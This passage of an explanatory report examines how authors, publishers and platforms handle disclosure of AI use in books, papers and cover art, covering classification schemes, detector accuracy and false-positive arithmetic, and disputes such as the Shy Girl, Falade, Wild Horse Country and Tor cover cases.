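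A novelist's comment on the Kill Zone Blog post shows how hard it can be to classify this kind of help. The novelist was using the AI model Kimi as an editor on a historical thriller of more than 97,000 words. The novelist wrote the words and Kimi critiqued them, but Kimi had also "handled extensive rewrites, whole plot changes" and the addition and removal of supporting characters. There may be nothing to declare if this means Kimi commented on the novelist's own rewrites, but a publisher would want to know if Kimi did the rewriting. The novelist felt that none of the fuss about AI-generated text applied, and compared Kimi to a paid editor on the phone.

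The clearest standard is probably that of the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, which rules out AI that rewrites full sentences. Authors who kept the earlier version can check this by comparing it with the edited text. A disclosure rule based on whether AI rewrote full sentences would leave much less room for argument about what "polishing" means.

### AI features in ordinary software

Some people use the AI features in their word processor or image editor without noticing. According to Saver's *Classifying AI use in writing for publication*, most journals exempt basic spelling and grammar checks. STM lists Microsoft 365's built-in editing tools as an example of refinement, which its 2023 guidelines said authors need not disclose.

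Exempting a whole program would be a mistake, because the same word processor may correct a comma and draft a page. STM exempts such tools only when authors use them to refine text written mainly by people. An author who has the built-in assistant write a paragraph is drafting with AI, just as they would be with a separate chatbot.

STM does not define AI, because opinions differ on whether older software such as spell-checkers should count. In doubtful cases, it recommends that publishers encourage authors to declare the tools they used. Emory University's *AI Content Generation & Proofing Guidelines* tell staff who are unsure to treat any tool that suggests or rewrites content as potentially AI-enhanced. But they add that staff generally need not disclose minor refinement, even when they used an AI tool for it.

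It can also be unclear whether a graph must be declared. STM's category for visualising data with AI leaves out traditional statistical software such as R. If a chatbot writes the R code for a graph, the researcher could argue that the category doesn't apply because R drew the graph, or that it does because the chatbot's code determined how the graph looks. A rule based on what AI contributed to the graph, rather than which program produced it, would remove the doubt.

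### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

Readers think disclosure is necessary more often than writers do, according to Fang, Wen and Lee's *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). They analysed answers from 727 participants recruited in the United States in August 2025. Each participant read about one piece of writing done with AI, such as a cover letter, a history article or a science fiction story, and imagined being either its reader or its writer. They then said whether the AI use needed to be disclosed.

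The descriptions differed in whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI, how much effort the writer made, whether the writer or the AI steered the work, and whether the writer used the AI's text directly or only as a reference.

In cases where, among other conditions, the AI took the lead and the writer used its text only as a reference, participants in the writer's position had 79.7% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than those in the reader's position. For example, if 80% of readers had said yes, about 45% of writers would have. When the writer steered the AI and the other conditions stayed the same, writers' odds were less than 5% below readers'.

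The gap between readers and writers closed mainly because readers were less likely to want disclosure when the writer had a clear plan and directed the AI towards it. Readers' odds of wanting disclosure were about 71% lower in that case. Writers' odds were slightly higher, though the increase may well be due to chance. Readers' odds were about 2.6 times as high when the writer had put much of the AI's text straight into the work as when the writer had used it only as a reference.

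How hard the writer worked did not significantly affect the demand for disclosure. The estimated effect was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 62% higher odds when the writer worked hard, so effort could still have a moderate effect. The result does not support authors who argue that months of careful prompting excuse them from declaring AI use. The purpose of the text, whether to entertain, to teach or to help someone judge the writer, also made no significant difference.

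Participants also appeared to find disclosure more necessary when the writer could not have done similar work without AI. This result is doubtful because the appendix swaps the meanings of "high" and "low" used in the main text. If the analysis followed the appendix, the finding would be reversed.

The participants all judged imagined situations, and people who publish under their own names may feel differently. Fang and colleagues expect that some participants in the writer's position said yes to appear honest, in which case the real gap is wider. For someone writing a rule, the most useful finding is that readers care who directed the work. Amazon's question does not reflect this, because a chapter that a novelist planned scene by scene and one that came from a single-line prompt get the same answer if a chatbot wrote the words.

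### Graded and task-by-task statements

A yes-or-no question cannot capture such differences, so several organisations have proposed more detailed statements. STM's classification, drawn up by a group that included staff from Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, divides AI use in preparing a manuscript into nine activities. These include refining, drafting and translating text, making illustrations, visualising data, tidying code and finding references. Another is presenting AI-made content as original research data, which STM recommends prohibiting.

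STM leaves the rules to publishers. It recommends that they decide, for each activity, whether to permit it, whether authors must declare it when they submit, and whether the declaration must also appear in the published paper. Publishers should also specify how much detail to give, such as the name of the tool or the exact prompts. If publishers adopted these categories, a researcher moving a rejected paper to another journal could describe the same work in the same words, even if the two journals had different rules on declaring it.

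The classification has two main gaps. It covers only the manuscript, so it omits AI used to gather or analyse data, which other researchers may most need to know about. It also records little about how much AI was used, since its drafting category includes both papers with one AI-written paragraph and papers written entirely by AI. According to Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens*, STM's joint work on a global reporting standard follows up on the classification. That work could address both gaps.

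Other organisations have also divided AI use by task. The JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance sets out several uses and explains when and how to disclose them, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). New guidelines for ghostwriters include a checklist for writers and clients to go through before signing a contract. Mediabistro, a careers site for media workers, considers this more productive than a vague "no AI" clause.

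Fang and colleagues propose a graded statement based on the four things they varied in their study. In their own paper, they rate their AI use as "high replaceability, high effortfulness, high intentionality, and low directness". Few readers would understand this without reading the paper. The authors also have to rate themselves, and readers can't know whether they could have managed without AI. The sentences that follow are far more informative: the authors checked grammar with Grammarly, occasionally had ChatGPT improve the fluency of sentences they had written, and used it to format a table.

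They also suggest that platforms could record how a writer works with AI and automatically draft a disclosure statement for the writer to correct. This would help writers who forget how they used AI. But a platform could not record chatbot conversations held elsewhere, and many writers would dislike having software monitor their drafting.

A simpler form could list the tasks and ask, for each one that applies, whether AI affected a few passages, many or most. Authors would still have to estimate, but not calculate a percentage or decide whether their work was "AI-generated". The novelist in the example could report that AI suggested the plot, rewrote two paragraphs, polished most of the text, translated all of it and made the cover. Amazon, the publisher and a curious reader could each find what they needed in that answer.

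## Checking whether a declaration is true

Creators can answer even a detailed disclosure form incorrectly, whether deliberately or by mistake. A publisher or editor who doubts an answer can run a detector, ask for earlier drafts, inspect the files, look for a machine-readable mark or question the author. A detector is the easiest option because it requires only the finished work. The detector tests described here all used text, so their results don't apply to detectors for images or music, such as Deezer's.

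### How accurate detectors are

Agents and publishers mostly use Pangram to detect AI writing, as Jane Friedman notes in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026). Independent tests suggest that it rarely flags human writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared it with two other commercial detectors, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and imitations of them by four AI models. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged the human passages.

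| Kind of text | Average length in words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

These figures are the detectors' best results, because Jabarian and Imas set each threshold to separate the human and AI passages as well as possible. When they instead used the midpoint of the scoring scale for every genre, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model.

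Later tests of Pangram had similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, ran three detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 10% of the fiction. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Pangram, report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents in English.

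A detector with a perfect test score can still make mistakes. If it makes none on *n* texts, its true error rate on similar texts is below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. This upper limit is 0.03% for the 9,687 documents and 0.6% for the 495 passages. An error rate of 0.6% would mean six false accusations per 1,000 human manuscripts.

Very short texts are harder for detectors to judge. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's false-positive rate rose to 2.5% on restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words. Pangram now treats texts of that length as out of scope, according to Kharisma's *Pangram 4 review* (2026). *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested the free detector Binoculars with a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts that were 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Binoculars wrongly flagged 16.7% of 50-token texts and 29.4% of 10-token texts. Publishers should therefore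 give little weight to a detector's score for a blurb or a caption.

A detector divides a whole book into many short windows, and each one is another chance for a mistake. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 0.04% for Pangram 3.3. If that rate applied to each window separately, about 8% of 200-window novels written entirely by people would have at least one flagged window. One flagged window in a long book is therefore weak evidence of AI use, but 50 would be hard to explain by chance.

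*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation also excludes AI translations and reference lists. Pangram therefore can't reliably check whether an author has made the declaration Amazon requires for AI translations.

Publishers can't assume that all AI detectors are equally accurate. The Authors Guild ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored all ten as 0% AI, while ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76% and Sidekicker.ai's from 71% to 100%. An accusation based only on a detector having flagged a book is therefore almost worthless without the detector's name and version.

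### Non-native writers

Detectors have a reputation for treating non-native writers unfairly, largely because of a 2023 study. It found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, Gizmodo reported. Pangram was not among the seven, and its own later tests on four collections of non-native English gave a false-positive rate of about 0.032%, according to GradPilot. However, independent tests of current commercial detectors on such writing are scarce. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three families of detectors, but only for Czech.

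Some free detectors are still unusable for checking declarations. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars, which did badly on very short texts, flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but a simple method that measures how predictable each word is flagged all of them.

The manuscripts came from an editing company, so Park and colleagues could also test the versions that human editors had corrected. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% after editing, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. With some detectors, hiring a human copyeditor could therefore make an author more likely to be falsely suspected of using AI.

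### What detectors miss

A detector that rarely flags human writing as AI may still miss a lot of AI text. Pangram says it has models that catch more AI text, but does not release them because they would also flag more human writing.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the detector Pangram 3.3.2 on scientific abstracts. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. The researchers also had 23 versions of AI models rewrite human abstracts, and Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of each version's 400 rewrites. Rewriting AI text can also lower the chance of detection. A low score therefore doesn't confirm an author's statement that they used no AI.

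Test results also go out of date quickly. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September, before Nakajima and Mizuno published their results. They recommend retesting a detector whenever a new AI model comes out, and including older models in the test because people still submit text written with them.

Running more detectors helps only if the publisher combines their results sensibly. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each AI version, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. When they counted an abstract as suspicious if any detector flagged it, they wrongly suspected 11.9% of the human abstracts.

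Requiring two detectors to agree should reduce false accusations, unless the author's style misleads both. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared Binoculars with an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. The two detectors flagged 5,278 pages in common, about as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. But requiring agreement lets more AI text through. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed 108 of 500 articles as human after an older version of Pangram had labelled all 500 as AI.

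### Asking a general AI model

An editor can also ask a general AI model who wrote a text. This used to work poorly, but Desai and colleagues found that the best current models are about as accurate as Pangram. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written documents as AI-written.

These models also give reasons, which an author can answer more easily than a percentage, but the reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because it mentioned a date before 2022. On texts in which AI had written or polished a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used this argument.

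Desai and colleagues also asked the models where a text's ideas came from. In a small set of stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-made 98% of the time. If that result holds up on novels, publishers may be able to check for AI-generated plots, which the Authors Guild advises authors to disclose. But five other leading models were right only 30% to 80% of the time on the same stories.

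Prizes and journals that hide authors' names should be careful with this method. From the text alone, Fable 5.2 also identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews.

### How many flags are wrong

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong can be much higher than its false-positive rate. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 contain undeclared AI text, and uses a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector flags 90 manuscripts correctly and nine of the other 900 by mistake, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If the false-positive rate is 5%, it flags 45 by mistake, and a third of its flags are wrong.

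The result also depends on how many authors use AI without declaring it. If only ten of the 1,000 manuscripts contain undeclared AI text, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate correctly flags nine of them and mistakenly flags about ten others. More than half of the authors it flags are then innocent, even though its error rates haven't changed.

The table gives the share of flags that are wrong, assuming the detector catches 90% of manuscripts with undeclared AI text. The last column uses the false-positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram.

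| Manuscripts with undeclared AI text, per 1,000 | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.02% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 | 33% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | 52% | 2% |

Suppose a share *p* of manuscripts contain undeclared AI text, and a detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest (its false-positive rate). The share of flags that are wrong is then *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

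With a false-positive rate as low as 0.02%, nearly all flags are correct even when few authors use AI. But that rate comes from scientific abstracts, and a publisher can't assume it holds for poetry or for a writer whose English is unusual. Missed AI text also raises the share of flags that are wrong. If the detector caught only 20 of the 100 manuscripts containing AI text and still wrongly flagged nine others, almost a third of its flags would be wrong.

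Editors can trust a detector's flag more if they test only manuscripts they already have good reason to suspect, for example because a quotation is invented, and not merely because they dislike the author's style.

### Why a correct flag does not prove a breach

Many rules permit AI polishing without a declaration, but a detector may flag polished text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that had received only light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Wiley's 2025 guidelines generally did not require authors to declare that kind of editing.

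Suppose that the publisher's rule exempts authors who use AI only for polishing, and that 60 of the 90 authors whom the detector correctly flagged had done only that. Then 69 of the 99 flagged authors, including the nine false positives, would have followed the rule.

Pangram's labels don't establish whether a declaration is true either. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" if it detects a certain amount of AI editing in the finished version, so a heavily edited AI draft could get that label even though Amazon counts it as AI-generated.

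Percentages are also easy to misread. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* scored each book by the share of its text windows that Pangram did not label as human-written. AI-assisted windows counted as much as those written entirely by AI, so a score of 30% did not mean that AI wrote 30% of the words. A publisher could not use such a score to enforce a contract that allows up to 5% AI-generated text.

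A detector also cannot identify who used AI. *Shy Girl*'s author said a hired editor had secretly used it. An author in that position did not knowingly make a false declaration.

### Drafts and version history

An editor can compare drafts to see when a flagged passage first appeared and whether the author had been working towards it. This is possible even for a newer book, whose author won't have the kind of pre-ChatGPT file that could have helped Orélien.

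Friedman warns against expecting too much from drafts and notes as evidence. A writer who is stuck can give a chatbot their notes and partial draft, then have it repair the plot or finish the book. Good notes make the chatbot more useful, so an author with genuine drafts may still have used AI for much of the final version. In November 2026, a literary agent dropped an author over suspected AI use even though the author had supplied 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans.

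Friedman concludes that writers gain little by specially creating a record of their work, and notes that Orélien's early drafts may have hurt his case. But if AI traces in a draft count against an author, their absence should count at least slightly in the author's favour. Drafts are most useful when the editor checks them against particular passages. A large set of notes, by itself, mainly shows that the author worked on the book.

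Version history gives more detail because it records changes within a file. Pangram offers a playback tool for Google Docs that can show whether someone typed a passage or pasted it in. If 2,000 polished words were pasted in at once, the editor has good reason to ask about them, but the author may have moved a chapter from another program. Typed text isn't proof of human authorship either, because the record doesn't show who composed the words.

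### File metadata and machine-readable marks

Most document files contain metadata such as the creation date, a user name and the program that saved the file. An AI tag in this metadata, like those in some of Orélien's working files, could also come from a permitted use such as proofreading.

Metadata is also easy to lose or alter by accident. When an author copies a novel into a new document, the old file's metadata does not carry over, and the new file may show a creation date years after the novel was written. A draft that the author emailed to someone at the time is better evidence of its date, because the recipient also has a copy.

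A machine-readable mark is stronger evidence than a detector score because the AI system added it when it produced the content. If an author told Amazon that a book contained no AI-generated images, but the cover carries an intact content credential identifying the image as AI-generated, the declaration was almost certainly false. This holds even if a hired designer made the cover, although the author may not have known that the designer used AI.

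Marks are less conclusive for text. A chatbot may mark a paragraph that it only polished, so a publisher still has to find out whether the author wrote the first version. A missing mark doesn't prove that the author wrote without AI, even now that EU law requires many AI providers to mark their output. The text may come from a system that doesn't, or copying and editing may have removed the mark. The publisher also needs software that can read that particular mark.

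### Questioning the author

Only the author, or someone who worked with them, can explain what an AI tool did and why. Editors have been unsure how to approach authors they suspect. This came up at a COPE forum, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing.

Friedman suggests that an editor might say, "I can tell AI has been involved in some way", and then ask how the author used it. This gives an author who used AI for something minor a chance to explain. But it is the wrong opening if the flag may be a mistake, because it assumes AI was involved. An editor could instead first ask which tools the author and any hired editors used, and for what, and then show the author the flagged passages. The answers may show that the author misunderstood the form or that someone else used the tool.

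Asking specific questions is more useful than asking the author to repeat a general denial. A researcher should be able to explain why a paper cites a particular source, and a novelist should be able to describe what changed between two drafts of a chapter. But an author who used AI heavily may know the work well enough to answer, and an honest author may have forgotten how they wrote a paragraph three years ago. Confident answers are therefore weak evidence unless something else supports them, such as a dated draft or the hired editor's account.

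## Acting on a suspected false declaration

Publishers and agents who doubt an author's word about AI seldom find proof either way, and they often have to decide quickly whether to go ahead with the book. In 2026, three novels lost their deals and a fourth lost its cover because of such doubts. The three novelists who lost deals all deny using AI to write their books.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, published it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Hachette says it requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026). It is unclear what Ballard told the company when it took on the finished book.

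Readers had complained about a novel's prose for months, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). In March, The New York Times approached Hachette with evidence that the novel appeared to be AI-generated. Within about a day, Hachette had cancelled the American edition and said it would stop selling the book in Britain.

The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that a test by Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, suggested AI had generated 78% of the text. The New York Times did its own analysis with several detectors. Futurism reports that Hachette told The Wall Street Journal its American and British imprints had conducted a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks". The investigation may therefore have started before the newspaper called.

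Ballard answered that she had not used AI herself, but that an editor she hired for the self-published edition had. She said she could not give details because she was pursuing legal action, and wrote that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

The 78% figure can't establish whether Ballard is right, because a detector may give a similar score whether an author generated the chapters or an editor ran them all through a chatbot. The most useful evidence would be the manuscript as Ballard sent it to the editor. If that version read as human and the edited one did not, it would support her account. In April the Authors Guild was still asking what Hachette's review had involved, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had made this comparison.

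### Jerry Falade's debut

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, wrote a crime novel called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won a 14-way auction for it with an offer of more than $2 million and planned to publish it in 2028, according to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026). The deal included a second book. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that Falade was also receiving offers for foreign and film rights.

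Falade's agents at Europa Content had questioned him about AI use while selling the book. Halfway through that process, an editor raised concerns and Falade then gave conflicting answers, the agent Marc Gerald told The Bookseller, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). The agents withdrew the novel on 29 July. In an email quoted by Plagiarism Today, they told publishers they could no longer "authenticate" how the book had developed from start to finish.

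Falade wrote on social media that he was "Definitely innocent!!!" He said the story, characters and voice were his own, and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages to show how the book developed, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). In a Wall Street Journal interview republished by To Vima, he called the accusations racially motivated.

The agents' stated reason was that they could not confirm how the book came about, which is a weaker claim than saying AI wrote it. An agent has good reason to worry when a client's answers change, but the cause can be innocent. An author could truthfully answer no to "Did AI write this?" and yes to "Did you use AI at all?" Outsiders would need to see both the questions and the answers to judge whether Falade contradicted himself. Agents can avoid some of this doubt by asking in writing about specific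 uses of AI.

SmarterArticles attributes the collapse partly to copyright, which in the United States does not protect machine-made text. A publisher that pays $2 million for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it. If nobody can prove who wrote the text, that right may be worth less, even if the author was honest.

### *Wild Horse Country*

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens said categorically that she had not used AI for her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, when the agent Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates took her on. O'Keefe described this assurance in a letter to colleagues that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. The agency's contract also forbids clients to use AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe then ran portions of the novel through two detectors, from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both classed them as human-written.

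In November, while the book was on offer in several countries, a British publisher told O'Keefe that Pangram had flagged text in it as AI-generated. According to Friedman, the publisher was Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK. O'Connor Mertens denied using a language model for her prose, but said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting. She gave O'Keefe the 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans.

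O'Keefe heard of the concern at nine in the morning and had dropped O'Connor Mertens as a client "out of an abundance of caution" by the time she wrote to colleagues that day. She suspended all pending deals for the novel and said she would unwind those already agreed. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), they reportedly included a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein, and the author is taking legal advice. O'Connor Mertens has since repeated her denial in a statement, citing her drafts, handwritten notes and research (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*).

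Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged a book that two other detectors had passed. One possible reason is that O'Keefe tested only portions of it. Pangram may also have detected something the others missed, or it may have been wrong. Its low error rate in independent tests makes a flag worth investigating. But O'Keefe called the result "very concerning" without giving a score, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pangram flagged a few pages or most of the book.

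O'Keefe could have compared the flagged passages across the drafts to see whether their wording changed suddenly, though hardly anyone could do this properly for 11 drafts in a day. An editor should also check the unflagged passages, because a detector can flag the wrong ones. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) describes a contributor who ran a partly AI-written report through Pangram, which correctly put the AI share at 9% but misidentified which parts were AI-written.

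### The cover Tor withdrew

The fourth dispute concerned a cover that Tor, a science fiction and fantasy publisher, had commissioned for *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a novel by two authors who write together as Ilona Andrews. According to *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover* (Andrews, 2026), their contract with Tor has a no-AI clause, and so do Tor's contracts with artists.

When Tor revealed the cover, readers suspected AI, and the authors learned of the problem from two artists' comments on Instagram. The authors asked Tor for proof that a person had made the art. The illustrator had earlier supplied a sketch, but it had looked like any other cover sketch and had not worried the authors.

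Tor said in a statement, which the authors published on 20 November, that it had learned generative AI was used in creating the cover without its knowledge or theirs. It did not explain how it found out or how much of the image AI had made. Neither Tor nor the authors named the illustrator or reported any response from that person, and the authors asked readers not to attack the illustrator on social media.

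Tor withdrew the design, and the novel will appear with a new cover. The company took full responsibility and promised stricter reviews. The authors now plan to ask for project files for all the art they commission, even from artists they have worked with before. They regret having to do so: "We can no longer vet the artist. We have to vet every individual painting."

Tor had faced two earlier disputes over AI covers, both involving stock images. In late 2022 it used one on the cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise*, according to Locus' *Tor AI Controversy* (2023). The cover of *Gothikana*, published by a Tor imprint in January 2024, used two images that Adobe Stock had marked as "generated with AI" (Publishers Weekly's *Tor Books Imprint Bramble Criticized for Use of AI-Generated Art* (2024)), but readers learned of this only when an influencer looked the images up.

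Other companies have stood by artists whom fans accused. In November 2026, Reddit users questioned seven illustrations in *Feybound*, a sourcebook for the role-playing game Pathfinder. Its publisher, Paizo, replied that the artist denied using AI and that its art director supported the artist, according to Entangled Text's *Paizo denies AI art in Feybound after fans flag seven* (2026). A year earlier, George R. R. Martin's art director had accepted an illustrator's unequivocal denial of using AI for an edition of *A Feast for Crows* (Golden, *FFC art accusations*, 2025). Paizo's and Tor's contracts both exclude AI, so the outcomes differed because the companies reached different conclusions about the artists' work.

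### Who had to prove what

Falade and O'Connor Mertens lost their deals without anyone announcing proof that they had used AI. The agents acted because they could no longer vouch for the manuscripts. Orélien's publisher in Quebec also dropped him, although it could not establish how much AI he had used.

In practice the authors had to prove that they had *not* used AI, which is very hard to do. Anyone with a detector can raise a doubt in minutes, but the author may need years of drafts to answer it, and even these can't rule out that the author used a chatbot in another browser window. O'Keefe did not explain in the letter what further evidence would have satisfied her, and an author can't plan for such a dispute without knowing which records an agent would accept.

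Agents have a reason to act quickly. Publishers in several countries were considering *Wild Horse Country*, partly because they trusted O'Keefe's word. If she had kept selling the book without mentioning the Pangram result, she would have misled them. But she could have told them about it and paused the sales while someone examined the drafts. Boréal took about a month to investigate Orélien's novel. A pause that long would have delayed O'Connor Mertens's deals and possibly lost her some of them, but she would have had a chance to save the rest.

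A publisher's right to end a contract under the originality warranty, by contrast, depends on what is in the book. Suspicion is not enough, although the contract may give the publisher other grounds for ending it. When Falade's and O'Connor Mertens's agents withdrew their books, no publisher had to show a breach. Authors should therefore check their agency agreement as carefully as their publishing contract, and ask what happens if someone questions their work.

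Many publishers still rely mainly on trust. Alana Wilcox, editorial director of Coach House Books in Toronto, says the company asks writers to be upfront about AI-generated material because detection tools aren't reliable (McGrath, 2026, *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*). Most big publishing houses had no clear rules for authors in April, according to The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy* (2026). In the same article, the novelist Rene Denfeld says a detector wrongly classed some of her writing as AI-generated.

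### When someone else used the tool

Ballard blames the AI use on an editor she hired, and Tor's statement points to someone involved in making the cover. The consequences depended largely on who had hired that person. Tor apologised to the authors and will replace the cover, which it had commissioned. Ballard was responsible to Hachette for her editor's work, so she lost both editions. The fix was also easier for Tor, because a publisher can replace a cover without changing the novel. To replace AI-edited prose, Ballard would have needed an earlier version of the whole text and a publisher willing to edit it again.

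An author who hires an editor should keep a copy of the manuscript as it was before the edit. A publisher taking on a self-published book should ask who has worked on the text and which tools they used, since most of the work was done before the publisher became involved.

### The Authors Guild's advice to publishers

On 13 October 2026, the Authors Guild updated its advice to publishers on using AI detectors and dealing with undisclosed AI use. The Guild says publishers have already cancelled several books for "ostensibly" containing AI-generated text, but leaves open whether the publishers were right.

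The Guild had asked about one such decision in April. It wanted to know what evidence The New York Times had shown Hachette, what Hachette's review involved, and whether Ballard had a chance to respond. A publisher could use the same questions to test its own procedure before it cancels a book.

On these questions, O'Keefe handled *Wild Horse Country* fairly well. She named the detectors and reported her client's denial to colleagues, including what O'Connor Mertens said about Grammarly. The weakness was the time allowed for the review. Falade's agents also questioned him before they withdrew his book, but they have not said publicly which answers conflicted. Tor admitted its own failure more openly than the others, although it too kept its evidence private.

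The Guild's own test of five detectors also suggests finding out how reliable a detector is before trusting its results, including clean ones. O'Keefe took two clean results as "extra reassurance", although some detectors miss a lot of AI text. To avoid surprises, an agent could agree with the author at the start which detector to use, test the whole manuscript, and discuss any flag before sending the book to publishers.

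The Authors Guild also tells editors and agents not to put an author's manuscript into a consumer chatbot without written permission. This matters more now that the best general AI models detect AI text about as well as Pangram, because a worried agent might ask one for a second opinion. If publishers do use such chatbots, the Guild wants them to opt out of having the manuscript used for training.

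None of this binds publishers or agents. *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI* (Warner) describes an industry with no agreed policy, where it is "every publisher for itself". In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, Kelly Farber, a literary scout who advises on books before publication, wants agents to act together on detection and writes of "witch hunts" in the industry. A common procedure would help authors most if it specified who may run a detector, which records count as evidence, and how long the author has to reply.

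### The range of sanctions

An organisation that concludes a declaration was false has much milder options than cancelling the work. The table lists the main sanctions, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | Example or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting or adding a statement | Journals and stores | ICMJE's guidance says a failure to disclose may require corrective action |
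| Replacing the affected part | Publishers | Tor's new cover |
| Suspending promotion or sales | Publishers, agents and stores | Boréal's pause in promoting Orélien's novel |
| Disqualifying an entry | Prizes | The Nebula Awards' ban on AI-written work |
| Cancelling or removing a work | Publishers and stores | Hachette's cancellation of *Shy Girl*; Amazon's power to remove books |
| Retracting a paper, which marks it as no longer part of the reliable scientific record | Journals | Undeclared AI use that makes the findings untrustworthy |
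| Ending the relationship or closing an account | Agents, publishers and platforms | O'Keefe's decision to drop her client; Amazon's power under its terms to close KDP accounts |

Some problems need little more than an honest correction. In May 2026, readers discovered that Steven Rosenbaum's nonfiction book *The Future of Truth* contained quotations that chatbots had apparently invented. Rosenbaum admitted using AI and took responsibility for the errors, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026). The publisher can find such errors without an AI detector by checking the quotations against their sources.

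The severity of a sanction should depend first on whether the creator knew the declaration was false. A researcher who forgot to mention a grammar tool can add a sentence to the paper. If a researcher had a chatbot invent the data and concealed this, the journal should retract the paper, because a new disclosure statement would not make the results trustworthy. Closing an account makes sense for someone who repeatedly uploads machine-written books with false declarations, but it is harsh for one misunderstood question, because the author may lose income from every other book on the platform.

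A publisher's response should depend partly on the strength of the evidence. A publisher can reasonably suspend a book over a well-founded doubt, because it can lift the suspension if the author produces a convincing draft. It should demand much better evidence before it cancels a book and announces the reason, because a later apology may not restore the author's reputation or bring back other publishers who had wanted the book.

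## What declaring AI use costs the creator

Creators who declare AI use may face a disclosure penalty, but only if their audience sees the declaration. Amazon keeps an author's declaration private, so it loses the author no readers, whereas Steam shows a developer's statement on the store page. Controlled experiments can isolate the disclosure penalty, which was not possible with Steam reviews.

### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

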